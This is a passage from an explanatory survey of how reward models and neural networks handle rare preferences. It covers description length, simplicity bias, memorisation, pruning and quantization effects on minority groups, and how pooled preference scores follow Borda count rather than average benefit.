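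Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average usefulness between two models, and that no method can do better. Halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repeats. The obvious method, which estimates each user's preference and averages the estimates, can need a number of repeats that grows with 1/Δ². One of their better algorithms stops at random after a few repeats and corrects for having stopped. In a simulation it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user and task on average, although it must be able to collect more.

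Their mathematics assumes that repeated answers are independent. But a person who sees the same pair twice will probably remember their first answer, so real repeats should provide less information. Asking similar questions may work better. Existing datasets also contain few repeats of any kind. Aiyer and Shao point out that an early 2024 dataset from Arena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each.

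### What an exception costs a neural network

The 200 bits in the example were an assumption. A neural network has no separate line for each exception, so it is hard to say how many bits an exception takes up. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the two-part code is awkward here because writing down the weights requires rounding them to some precision, and the precision affects the trade-off between the two parts. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adds that the same model can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another.

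Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") avoids writing down the weights. It works like this:

1. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks, the same inputs and the same training procedure.
2. Alice encodes the first block of labels using the network's current predictions, and Bob decodes them.
3. Both train their networks on the labels sent so far, which leaves them with identical networks again.
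4. They repeat this with each new block until Bob has all the labels.

At the end, Bob also has the trained network, though Alice never sent its weights. Early labels take many bits because the network predicts them badly, and later ones take fewer. The number of bits used beyond what the finished network would have needed for the same labels is an estimate of the network's description length. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

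The method can give surprisingly short codes. Blier and Ollivier's *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) applied it to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and encoded the labels in 4,100 bits, about 2% of their length without a model. The network it used classified 99.5% of the test images correctly.

Yang and colleagues have since proved that, if a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the excess is on average an upper bound on a particular description length of the trained weights. A reward model trained on raters who disagree doesn't fit its data that closely, so for reward models the excess remains a reasonable estimate, but without that guarantee.

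Prequential coding also lets us translate the 200 bits into a number of examples. A network that applies the majority's rule to the minority wastes 1.2 bits on each of the minority's choices. If it did this for 167 choices and then suddenly got the rest right, it would have wasted 200 bits. An exception with a description length of 200 bits is therefore one that the network needs roughly 167 examples to learn. The description length depends on the training procedure as well as the value, as Donoway and colleagues stress, so the same exception may take few bits for one network and many for another.

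### A test with coloured digits

Many experiments have found that neural networks prefer simple functions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, asked whether MDL can predict when a network will give up a simple rule for a more complicated one. In their theory, a network trained on N examples ends up with the model that minimises

L(model) + N × KL(truth, model)

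Here KL(truth, model) is the average number of bits wasted per label by using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. Plotted against N, each model is a straight line. A simple model starts low and climbs steeply, while a complex one starts high and climbs slowly. They cross at

N = (L(complex) − L(simple)) / (KL(truth, simple) − KL(truth, complex))

This is the break-even point again, with any two models in place of a shared rule and an exception.

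To test the prediction, Marty and colleagues adapted Colored MNIST, an existing image benchmark. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to say whether it is below 5. Every image belongs to one of two "environments", which the network is not told, and can carry three clues:

- The shape of the digit determines the label, except that the researchers can flip a fraction of the labels at random.
- In one environment, images labelled low are green and those labelled high are red. In the other, the colours are reversed.
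- A watermark in the rightmost column of pixels comes from a bank of random patterns that belongs to the environment. A network that has memorised the patterns can work out the environment and then read the label off the colour.

In the first scenario, 75% of the images came from one environment, with no flipped labels and no informative watermark. The colour rule is simple, and it is right for every image in the larger environment and none in the smaller one. The shape rule is harder to learn but always right. Since the colour rule leaves 0.81 bits per label unexplained, each extra 1,000 bits needed to describe the shape rule should delay the switch from colour to shape by about 1,200 images.

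In the second, the environments were equally common, which made colour useless on its own. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could predict at most 85% of them correctly. Each environment had 50 watermark patterns, and a network that memorised all 100 could in principle get every label right, because the colours followed the flipped labels. The theory predicts that a network will rely on shape with a moderate amount of data and on watermarks with more.

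Marty and colleagues estimated the description length of each rule by prequential coding, using networks trained on images in which they had shuffled all the other clues. They also trained ordinary networks on datasets of increasing size, then shuffled one clue at a time in the test images. The drop in accuracy showed how much each network relied on that clue.

The networks switched at about the predicted sizes in both scenarios. Across experiments that varied the amount of noise and the number of watermark patterns, the predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976. Making colour less reliable made the networks switch to shape earlier, and adding watermark patterns made them switch away from shape later. The main difference from the theory was that real networks switched gradually, using a mixture of clues around the switch point, whereas the idealised learner drops one clue entirely.

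The first scenario is a small-scale version of the worry about minorities. On small datasets, the networks relied on a rule that works for the larger group and fails for the smaller one. More data fixed this, partly because a single better rule existed for both groups.

In the second scenario, simplicity helped. The watermark rule is the most accurate one for the training images, but it fails in a new environment with different watermarks or colours. Reliance on shape, the cue that would still work there, peaked at intermediate amounts of data. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the data can keep a network from learning complicated cues that won't hold in new environments. Together, the two scenarios suggest that the best amount of data is enough to rule out the crude shortcut but too little to make the elaborate rule worth its description length.

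The watermark rule has the same form as an exception for a visible minority, since it identifies the group and then applies that group's rule. Marty and colleagues count it as a failure because the link between colour and label is an accident of the environment. If the groups were religious and secular users who want different kinds of comfort, the same behaviour would be a success. The number of bits saved doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a preference for simplicity holds back lasting differences between groups along with accidental ones.

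The experiment used image labels, not people's values. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, and started from random weights, because prequential coding requires training a new network for every point on the curve. The clues were cleanly separable, which the reasons behind people's choices rarely are. The results are good evidence that the break-even formula describes how some networks learn, but they do not show where the break-even point lies for a reward model.

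### Exceptions that a model already knows

Ngo's point about concepts also applies to exceptions. An exception should take fewer bits if the language model behind the reward model has already learned the custom from its training text. Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on other data reduces the number of bits complex rules need. They didn't test this, but Donoway and colleagues report a related result from a companion study of language models. Training a model in advance on a skill such as multiplication in a different notation reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100.

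Donoway and colleagues illustrate how little information may be enough with the question "What is 2 + 2?", where "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct replies. A model that can already produce either may need only one example to see which kind the user wants.

A custom might work in the same way. Suppose a language model has read about 1,000 mourning customs and treats them as equally likely. Specifying which one a group follows then takes about 10 bits instead of 200. For a group that makes up 1% of raters, the exception would be worth its description length after about 840 comparisons, including about eight from the group, rather than 16,900. With choices as noisy as 80 to 20, a developer would want more than eight before trusting the result. The twentyfold reduction is within the range that Donoway and colleagues report, but their tasks were arithmetic and reasoning, and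 it is still a guess that values behave similarly.

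## What trained neural networks do with rare cases

Marty and colleagues trained small networks that switched from a simple rule to a better one at roughly the point where the better rule's improved fit to the data outweighed its longer description. In some other experiments, networks ignored a better rule altogether, and in others they memorised odd examples that no general rule covered. A reward model that ignored better rules could erase rare values, while one that memorised odd examples might preserve them, so it matters which behaviour is more likely.

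### Ignoring the harder clue

The best-known experiments on simplicity bias are in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). They used datasets with several clues to the right label, and counted a clue as simpler if the boundary needed to separate the labels with it was less complicated. In one dataset, a single cut-off on the simplest clue separated the two labels. Along each of the other clues, the labels alternated in five bands, so a network needed four cut-offs. Each clue alone was enough to predict the label perfectly.

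Shuffling the simple clue across the test examples reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones barely changed it. The same thing happened with images that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photo of a car or truck, where the networks relied on the digit and ignored the photo.

Next, Shah and colleagues made the simple clue uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a network using only that clue could reach at most 95% accuracy. The networks still relied only on that clue, though any of the complex clues could have given them 100%. Combining several networks did not reliably fix the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately misleading inputs.

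More data might have helped. The noisy clue works 95% of the time and leaves only 0.1 bits per label unexplained. By the formula that Marty and colleagues tested, even an ideal learner should therefore need 10,000 more examples before switching to the complex rule for each extra 1,000 bits in that rule.

The datasets were also artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers have no general definition of a "feature", so they study data in which they planted the features themselves. Nobody knows, for example, how many cut-offs a network needs to recognise that a grieving user would like religious comfort.

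### Where the bias comes from

Recent work suggests that most simplicity bias is already present in a network before training starts. Researchers had long suspected that it came from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step during training.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied networks that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions of this kind, but only 128 possible input combinations, so each function can be written out in full and its complexity measured by how well a standard compression method shortens it. They gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often, and the probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity.

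Since the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, a learner without this bias would nearly always end up with a complex one. When Mingard and colleagues supplied the answers for 64 of the 128 inputs, about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fitted them all, and a learner that picked one of these functions at random did no better than chance on the other 64.

Drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakened the bias toward simple functions. Networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on simple targets than networks with the usual strong bias, and both did poorly on very complex targets. Among functions that fitted the training data, gradient descent found each one about as often as random weights would have produced it. So the preference for simple functions comes mostly from the architecture and the starting weights rather than from training. With the usual strong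 bias, the function that networks found most often was typically simpler than the true one.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace much of networks' preference for simplicity to the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. The standard choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The researchers searched for activation functions that would improve predictions on particular datasets. For image classification, they found hardly any improvement over ReLU. On 16 real-world tables of data, however, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and new activation functions closed the gap by letting the networks learn more complex functions.

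Their explanation is that a small change in a table, such as a different day of the week, can abruptly change the right answer. Exceptions to values can be abrupt too. For the survey respondent who wanted a chatbot never to sound human "unless otherwise asked", a few extra words in the prompt reverse which reply is better. A bias that suits photographs may therefore suit values less well, though neither study tested this. Both studies mainly used small networks that started from random weights. A reward model starts from a language model, so what counts as simple for it also depends on the text that language model was trained on.

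### What simplicity can guarantee

Simple models have a reputation for being safer bets, and statistical learning theory does contain a guarantee of this kind. Suppose a developer settles on 1,000 candidate rules before seeing any data, and one of them fits 1,000 training cases perfectly. With 95% confidence, that rule will be wrong on less than 1% of new cases of the same kind:

error ≤ (ln 1,000 + ln 20) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0099

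The formula's guarantee comes from having few candidate rules, not from their simplicity. When there are only 1,000 candidates, a bad one is unlikely to fit 1,000 cases by luck, even if every candidate is extremely complicated.

In their philosophical critique *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that the classical theorems are about the simplicity of a whole class of models. A modern network can represent too many functions for these theorems to be useful. In newer explanations, training selects a simple function from this enormous class, but no theorem connects the simplicity of a single function to good predictions. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle.

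This assumes that the truth is simple in the way the network is biased toward. Mingard and colleagues largely agree, since they credit the success of neural networks to this bias together with structured data, and note that no learner beats any other on average across all possible targets. The assumption has worked very well for images. But the bottleneck argument and the complexity thesis disagree about whether it holds for values, so a reward model's simplicity is not independent evidence that it represents people's values correctly.

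### Memorising rare examples

Large networks can also fit examples that follow no simple pattern, and this sometimes makes them more accurate. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) defines an example's label as memorised if a learner predicts it after training on the full dataset but probably would not have done so if that example had been left out.

Memorising answers helps a learner with rare cases, even though it looks like a failure to find a rule. Feldman argues that in many datasets much of the difficulty lies in a "long tail" of rare cases, with too few examples of each to learn a rule from. A learner may see such a case only once. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 rare situations, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming up, so that together they account for 10% of cases. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, about 37% of the situations never appear, 37% appear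 exactly once and 26% appear more than once.

Suppose the general rule gives the wrong answer in all of them. A learner that treats an example it has seen only once as a fluke will get about 7.4% of future cases wrong. One that memorises such examples, and applies each to later cases of the same situation, will get 3.7% wrong, half as many.

An MDL learner would have no reason to memorize the exceptions. A rule that is right in 9,000 of 10,000 cases leaves about 4,700 bits of labels unexplained, and listing the 1,000 exceptions also takes about 4,700 bits. The list is useful only if the same situations come up again, which a count of bits in the existing data does not measure.

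According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments support the theory for both images and language. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of them. The survey cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical datasets, and that memorising hurts performance when many labels are wrong.

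A network with a simplicity bias can still memorise exceptions while generalising from them as little as possible. Shah and colleagues mention a classifier that tells swans from bears by colour, which works except on white polar bears. A large network could memorise the few polar bears in its training data and still classify new ones as swans, unless they closely resembled the memorised ones. In the same way, a reward model might learn that one mourner preferred a prayer without learning to recognise other people who would want one.

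Reward models also face much noisier labels than most image classifiers. Suppose 10% of cases are real exceptions to a general rule and people choose against their own preference 20% of the time. Then 26% of all choices go against the rule, and more than two-thirds of those are mistakes in ordinary cases. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that a learner cannot statistically distinguish mislabelled examples from useful examples of rare groups during training. It learns many preferences that nobody has if it memorises both, and loses the rare ones if it memorises neither.

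### What regularisation and early stopping change

Developers commonly limit memorisation through regularisation, which adds a penalty for complexity to the training loss, and early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every example. Both make rare exceptions harder to learn, as a one-weight model of an exception shows.

Take the earlier question on which the majority picks reply A 80% of the time and a visible minority picks it 20% of the time. Let the reward model give A the majority's lead of log 4, and subtract a weight w from that lead for members of the minority. If the minority supplies a share p of the comparisons and the penalty is (λ/2)w², training settles where the pull of the minority's choices equals the pull of the penalty:

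p × (σ(log 4 − w) − 0.2) = λw

With no penalty, w comes to 2.77 and the model predicts the minority's choices correctly. With λ at 0.01, the result depends heavily on the size of the group:

| Minority's share of comparisons | Predicted chance that a member picks A (true value 20%) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 71% |

The model has the information to identify members of the smallest group, but it still predicts that they will side with the majority. More data with the same mix of people won't change this, because the penalty applies to the average loss and so keeps the same relative weight as the dataset grows. The relative weight of a description length shrinks as the dataset grows, so a fixed penalty can remove a value that MDL would eventually keep.

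Early stopping can end training before a model has learned exceptions for small groups. In the same model without the penalty, w grows at a rate proportional to p, so an exception for 1% of people takes ten times as many training steps to reach a given strength as an exception for 10%. Developers often stop training when the average loss on a separate set of examples no longer improves, and a rare exception barely affects that average.

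These numbers are only illustrations, because real networks share weights between groups. The same arithmetic applies to errors, since one mislabelled comparison is also a tiny share of the data. This is why both methods protect a model from noise.

### Easy cues in reward models

Recent tests have found that reward models rely heavily on cues that are much easier to detect than quality. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite a reply to each one, exaggerating the feature and changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of reward models and of chatbots acting as judges.

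The reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. They preferred replies with lists in 89.5% of cases, but people liked lists too, and the two disagreed only about 15% of the time on that feature. Overall, the five features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive one with a reward model's (+0.36).

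Part of the explanation is in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons that had helped to train the reward models, raters picked the reply with a list 65.5% of the time when only one reply had one. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, which is barely a preference. But if two replies differ only in jargon, a reward model that has learned this slight preference will score the one with more jargon higher every time, if only by a little. The study counted which reply scored higher and not by how much, so a weak tendency looks like a firm preference in its results.

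A weak tendency can have a large effect on the chatbot. A 54.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.18. If the final training step starts from two equally likely replies and uses a β of 0.1, the trained chatbot will give the one with jargon 85% of the time.

Correcting a bias in a reward model can produce the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Each of a set of school mathematics problems had a concise correct answer, a padded version nearly three times as long, and a wrong answer. An older model gave padded answers higher scores. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that preference, gave them lower scores, and so picked the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long.

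All five models also preferred a blunt wrong answer to the same wrong answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. Adding such a phrase to the correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five would serve users who value candour about uncertainty badly.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining the model. To correct for length, for example, they averaged the model's embeddings of long answers and of short ones, took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length, and removed that component from every embedding before the model scored it. The method worked for length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list, but did not work well for flattery or for a preference for the style of particular language models. The researchers think these last two biases are more entangled with other features.

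These results fit the idea that networks are biased towards simple functions, but they don't prove it, because raters' habits and the choice of training data also push models towards the same cues. The change in newer models suggests that the data determines whether a reward model scores longer answers higher or lower. Both kinds of model apply a general rule about length, even though the length people want depends on the question and on who is asking. Removing the cue could have a similar drawback, since a model that can't detect length may be less able to learn that some users want longer answers.

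### Shrinking a network while the data stay the same

In all of these cases, the data and the network's preferences both affect the result. Compressing a trained network changes it while holding the data fixed. Developers do this to make networks cheaper to run, either by pruning, which removes weights or whole layers, or by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Any change in behaviour then comes from the network's reduced capacity.

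The compression studies measure accuracy, error rates and social bias, not whether a model retains people's values. Lower capacity also differs from a preference for simple functions, because rounding the weights can make a network's behaviour more erratic as well as simpler.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, pruned networks that sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, training 30 networks at each level of pruning. Removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by only about 4 points, from 76.7% to 72.6%. But for 637 of the categories, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. Some categories gained relative to the rest, though the losses were larger and more concentrated. Two methods of storing the weights as 8-bit numbers affected 119 and 144 categories, but the significance test would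 flag about 50 of the 1,000 by chance.

The researchers also asked 85 people to describe a sample of the images that pruned and unpruned networks usually labelled differently. They found that 44% of these images required a fine distinction, such as one between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other images. This is the closest the compression studies come to fine-grained values. However, 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Pruning therefore removed both fine detail and some memorised errors, much as one would expect from *SoK*'s point about mislabelled examples.

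In a follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. After the researchers pruned 95% of the weights, the networks wrongly labelled men as blond 50% more often than before, and women 6% more often. They concluded that compression sacrifices rare features to preserve overall performance.

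The paper's other results are less one-sided. The 50% increase for men was from 0.9% to about 1.4%, and it applies to men who are not blond, a common group in the data. The unpruned networks already missed 63% of blond men, and pruning raised this to about 68%. The miss rate for blond women rose more, from 19% to about 27%. Total errors grew by about a quarter for both sexes. Blond men, the rarest group, had by far the highest error rate, but most of that disadvantage existed before pruning.

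### Why pruning hurts some groups more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer an explanation. They prove that the extra loss a group suffers from pruning has an upper limit of approximately

‖g‖ × d + ½ λ × d²

Here d is how far pruning moves the network's weights. The gradient g measures how steeply the loss on the group's own examples changes with the weights at the end of training, and λ (unrelated to the earlier penalty) measures how sharply that loss curves.

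The first term links the damage to group size. Training stops when the examples' pulls on the weights cancel out. With two groups, each group's size times its average pull must be equal and opposite to the other's, so if one group has nine times as many examples, the smaller one's average pull is nine times as strong. The weights end up close to what suits the majority but not the minority, so changing them can do the minority more damage. In the paper's experiments on classifying faces by ethnicity, pruning hardly affected accuracy for the largest group, with 42% of the images, but sharply reduced it for the smallest, with 7%.

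The second term depends less on a group's size. Tran and colleagues show that it can be large when the network makes many errors on the group or when the group's examples lie near the boundary between two answers. A value that a reward model has only just learned would probably meet at least one of these conditions. The two terms only set an upper limit on the damage, so a group may be unharmed even when both are large.

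*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a bias for simplicity can widen the performance gap between groups because one group's cases are more complex for the model, even when the groups are equally large and the data has no obvious shortcuts. Collecting equal numbers of comparisons from each group would therefore not necessarily give equal accuracy.

### Pruned speech models

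A recent study of speech recognition also suggests that small numbers are not the whole cause. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed layers from the part of a system that processes audio, two at a time, and retrained the component that connects it to a language model. They then counted the words it got wrong in 26,417 recordings from a test set called Fair-Speech. These are the error rates for the largest version of the system:

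| Speakers | Share of test recordings | All layers | 2 removed | 8 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 27.2% | 28.1% | 51.0% |
| White | 21% | 20.6% | 20.1% | 31.7% |
| Asian | 15% | 13.7% | 13.1% | 26.5% |
| Native Hawaiian | 4% | 13.4% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Everyone | 100% | 21.6% | 21.1% | 37.6% |

Removing two layers slightly improved the average error rate but made the system significantly worse for Black speakers. With eight layers removed, their error rate rose by 23.8 points, compared with 16 points across all speakers. Black speakers are the largest group in the test, so a group can lose more than average even when it makes up a large share of the people a system serves. However, the researchers used Fair-Speech only for testing, so its make-up doesn't show how much speech from Black speakers was in the training data. A shortage there could still be part of the cause.

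Whether the disparity grew also depends on how it is measured. The gap between Black and Asian speakers grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points, but the ratio of their error rates fell slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92, because both groups ended up with many errors. The ratio between South Asian and American accents was similarly stable in Common Voice, another collection of English recordings. Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

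They also tried adding a small set of trainable weights to the language model. This lowered the average error rate at every level of pruning, but it helped Asian speakers more than Black speakers, who had lost the most from pruning. With ten layers removed, it recovered 8 points for Asian speakers and 3.3 for Black speakers.

### Quantized language models

Studies of quantized language models have found large changes in individual answers but no consistent loss for minorities. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 tests of social bias. In one test, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall score did not change significantly. Answers the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change, which is consistent with Tran and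 colleagues' point about cases near a boundary. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

The changes went in both directions and averaged about zero, but they could be large for particular groups. One quantized model gave 14.1% fewer biased responses about short people, and another gave 18.6% more about men. These are the extremes among many combinations of model and group, so they overstate the typical change. Overall, the changes look more like added noise than a steady drift towards the majority.

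In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested four models and seven ways of quantizing them. Stereotyping and unfair decisions in generated text did tend to increase slightly, particularly under strong compression, while toxic language decreased. But the gaps between demographic groups mostly stayed the same, except on some measures of fairness. Neither study gives much reason to think that quantization routinely affects small groups more than others.

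Quantization clearly does erase rare things in one respect. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and its last layer stores a row of numbers for each. To choose the next token, the model compares every row with its current internal state and usually takes the best match. Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, looked for tokens that can never be the best match, whatever the input. This happens, for example, when rounding makes two rows identical, because neither can then beat the other.

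Simple rounding to 8 bits removed more than 800 tokens from the set that Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small multilingual model, can output. Across all the settings Pappalardo tried, the model lost 3,827 tokens that belong to a particular script. Only 266 of these were in the Latin alphabet, although Latin tokens dominate the model's vocabulary. This is probably because tokens that are rare in the training text have short rows in the last layer that lie very close together, so rounding merges them first. Methods that leave the last layer at higher precision avoid the problem.

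The loss did not show up in a reading comprehension test. With 550 of the model's 2,550 Thai tokens silenced, its accuracy in Thai rose from 32.1% to 35.3%, which could easily be chance. But the test was multiple-choice, so guessing would score 25%, and a model can pick an answer without writing Thai.

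## What is lost when many people's preferences become one score

Even a reward model that has learned every rare case has to give each reply a single score, though the people it learned from may disagree about which reply is better. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this score reflects how often people prefer a reply to other replies, which can differ from how much the reply benefits people on average.

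### Choices that depend on something unseen

The rater's identity is the most obvious kind of hidden context, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also include factors such as the day of the week, the instructions the rater was following and momentary lapses of judgment. They model differences in values and random mistakes the same way.

In one hypothetical example, a company's chatbot advises students on applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else, so training on their answers makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

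### A small example

Suppose there are two replies, and 80% of people prefer A by 1 unit while 20% prefer B by 5 units. People are better off with B on average, by 0.2 units:

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2

Let each person choose according to their own Bradley-Terry model, so that people who care more choose more reliably. Members of the majority then pick A 73.1% of the time, and members of the minority pick it 0.7% of the time. The pooled rate is

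P(A preferred to B) = 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.007 = 0.586

A pooled reward reproduces this rate by scoring A higher by log(0.586 / 0.414), or about 0.35. It fits the choices perfectly but ranks A first, even though the other reply has the higher average benefit.

Once people pick the same option almost every time, caring more about it hardly changes their choices. The minority already picks B 99.3% of the time, so if its members cared ten times as much, the pooled rate for A would only fall from 58.6% to 58.5%. A weak preference does show up in choices, because people who hardly care choose almost at random. If the majority preferred A by less than about half a unit, the minority's choices would make the pooled reward higher for B than for A.

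More data of this kind would not help, because a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.35 units produces the same 58.6%, and in that population A really is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, which is consistent with what Shirali and colleagues found.

### Ranking by average win rate

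When there are more than two replies, a pooled reward ranks them by Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it would win against the others.

The result follows from the way each comparison pulls on the scores. Training settles when the pulls on every reply's score cancel out, which means that for each reply a, summing over all other replies b,

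Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number a actually gets. A reply with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it has more predicted wins. Because the two sides are equal, it also has more actual wins, so the scores rank the replies in Borda order.

This assumes unlimited data, raters who see every pair equally often, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward built as a weighted sum of fixed features cannot always reproduce the Borda ranking. Borda count therefore only approximates how a real reward model ranks replies.

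Borda count and majority rule can pick different winners. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the example of five people ranking three colours. Two of them prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins 7 of its comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so Borda count ranks red first, although blue is the favourite of three of the five people. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices scores red about 0.3 points above blue. It predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

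Pooling helped a minority here because everyone else found its favourite option acceptable. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency to favour broadly acceptable options helps explain why some chatbots feel like "the safe average".

The same paper warns that adding similar options can change the winner. In the colour example, everyone ranks green directly after red, and without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. If blue were a religious reply and red and green were similar secular ones, adding the green reply would make the red one win. Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots' replies were nearly all secular, so near-duplicates of this kind are probably common in real comparisons.

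Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who like blue best claimed to prefer green to red, blue would win with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4.

Replies that divide people tend to do badly under this rule. In effect, Borda count replaces the value a person puts on a reply with the reply's position in that person's ranking, so loving a reply counts for little more than liking it best. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated this with replies numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued a reply below 0.8 at its number. Half the population valued a reply above 0.8 at twice its number, and the other half valued it at zero. The average value of a reply therefore always equaled its number, so reply 1 was the best. But by the Borda formula, reply 1 wins only 55% of its comparisons, the same as the uncontroversial reply at 0.45. The rewards they fitted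 followed the Borda count closely.

Ignoring how strongly people feel has some advantages. A rule that followed average benefit would let a small group with extreme preferences decide what everyone gets, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be quite dangerous. They also prove that pooled preferences and average benefit rank replies the same way when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply. Pooling is therefore fairly safe when raters differ only through ordinary noise, but much less so for a subject like religion, where people's reactions vary far more for some replies than for others.

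### Two objectives in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a preference dataset in which raters often disagree, to test the effect of hidden context. Raters chose the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful reply in the other half, but the training data for an ordinary reward model doesn't include which standard applied.

The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then gave the models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

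| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but lost much of the protection that the harmlessness data could provide. Pooling here weakened harmlessness, a value that few people would dispute.

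To detect such conflicts, the researchers had a model predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. In one version, the reply explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop reveals that the scores also depended on context nobody had labelled.

Another version preferred the harmful reply 32.1% of the time when replies were compared by average score, but only 13.4% of the time when each was judged by the bottom 1% of its range of scores. Accuracy on helpfulness did not fall. Judging replies by their lowest scores is a sensible precaution against jailbreaks, but it would be a poor way to treat minority values, because a reply that a minority loves and most people dislike also has a wide range of scores and would be ranked lower.

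### How far the average can fall

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case. In its model, each person's benefits range from 0 to 1, and a person picks A over B with probability σ(s × (benefit of A − benefit of B)), where a larger s means that people choose more reliably.

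In the example with A and B, s is 5. The minority gets a benefit of 1 from B, and the majority gets 0.2 from A. On average, B is worth 0.2 and A is worth 0.16, so always giving A has a distortion of 1.25.

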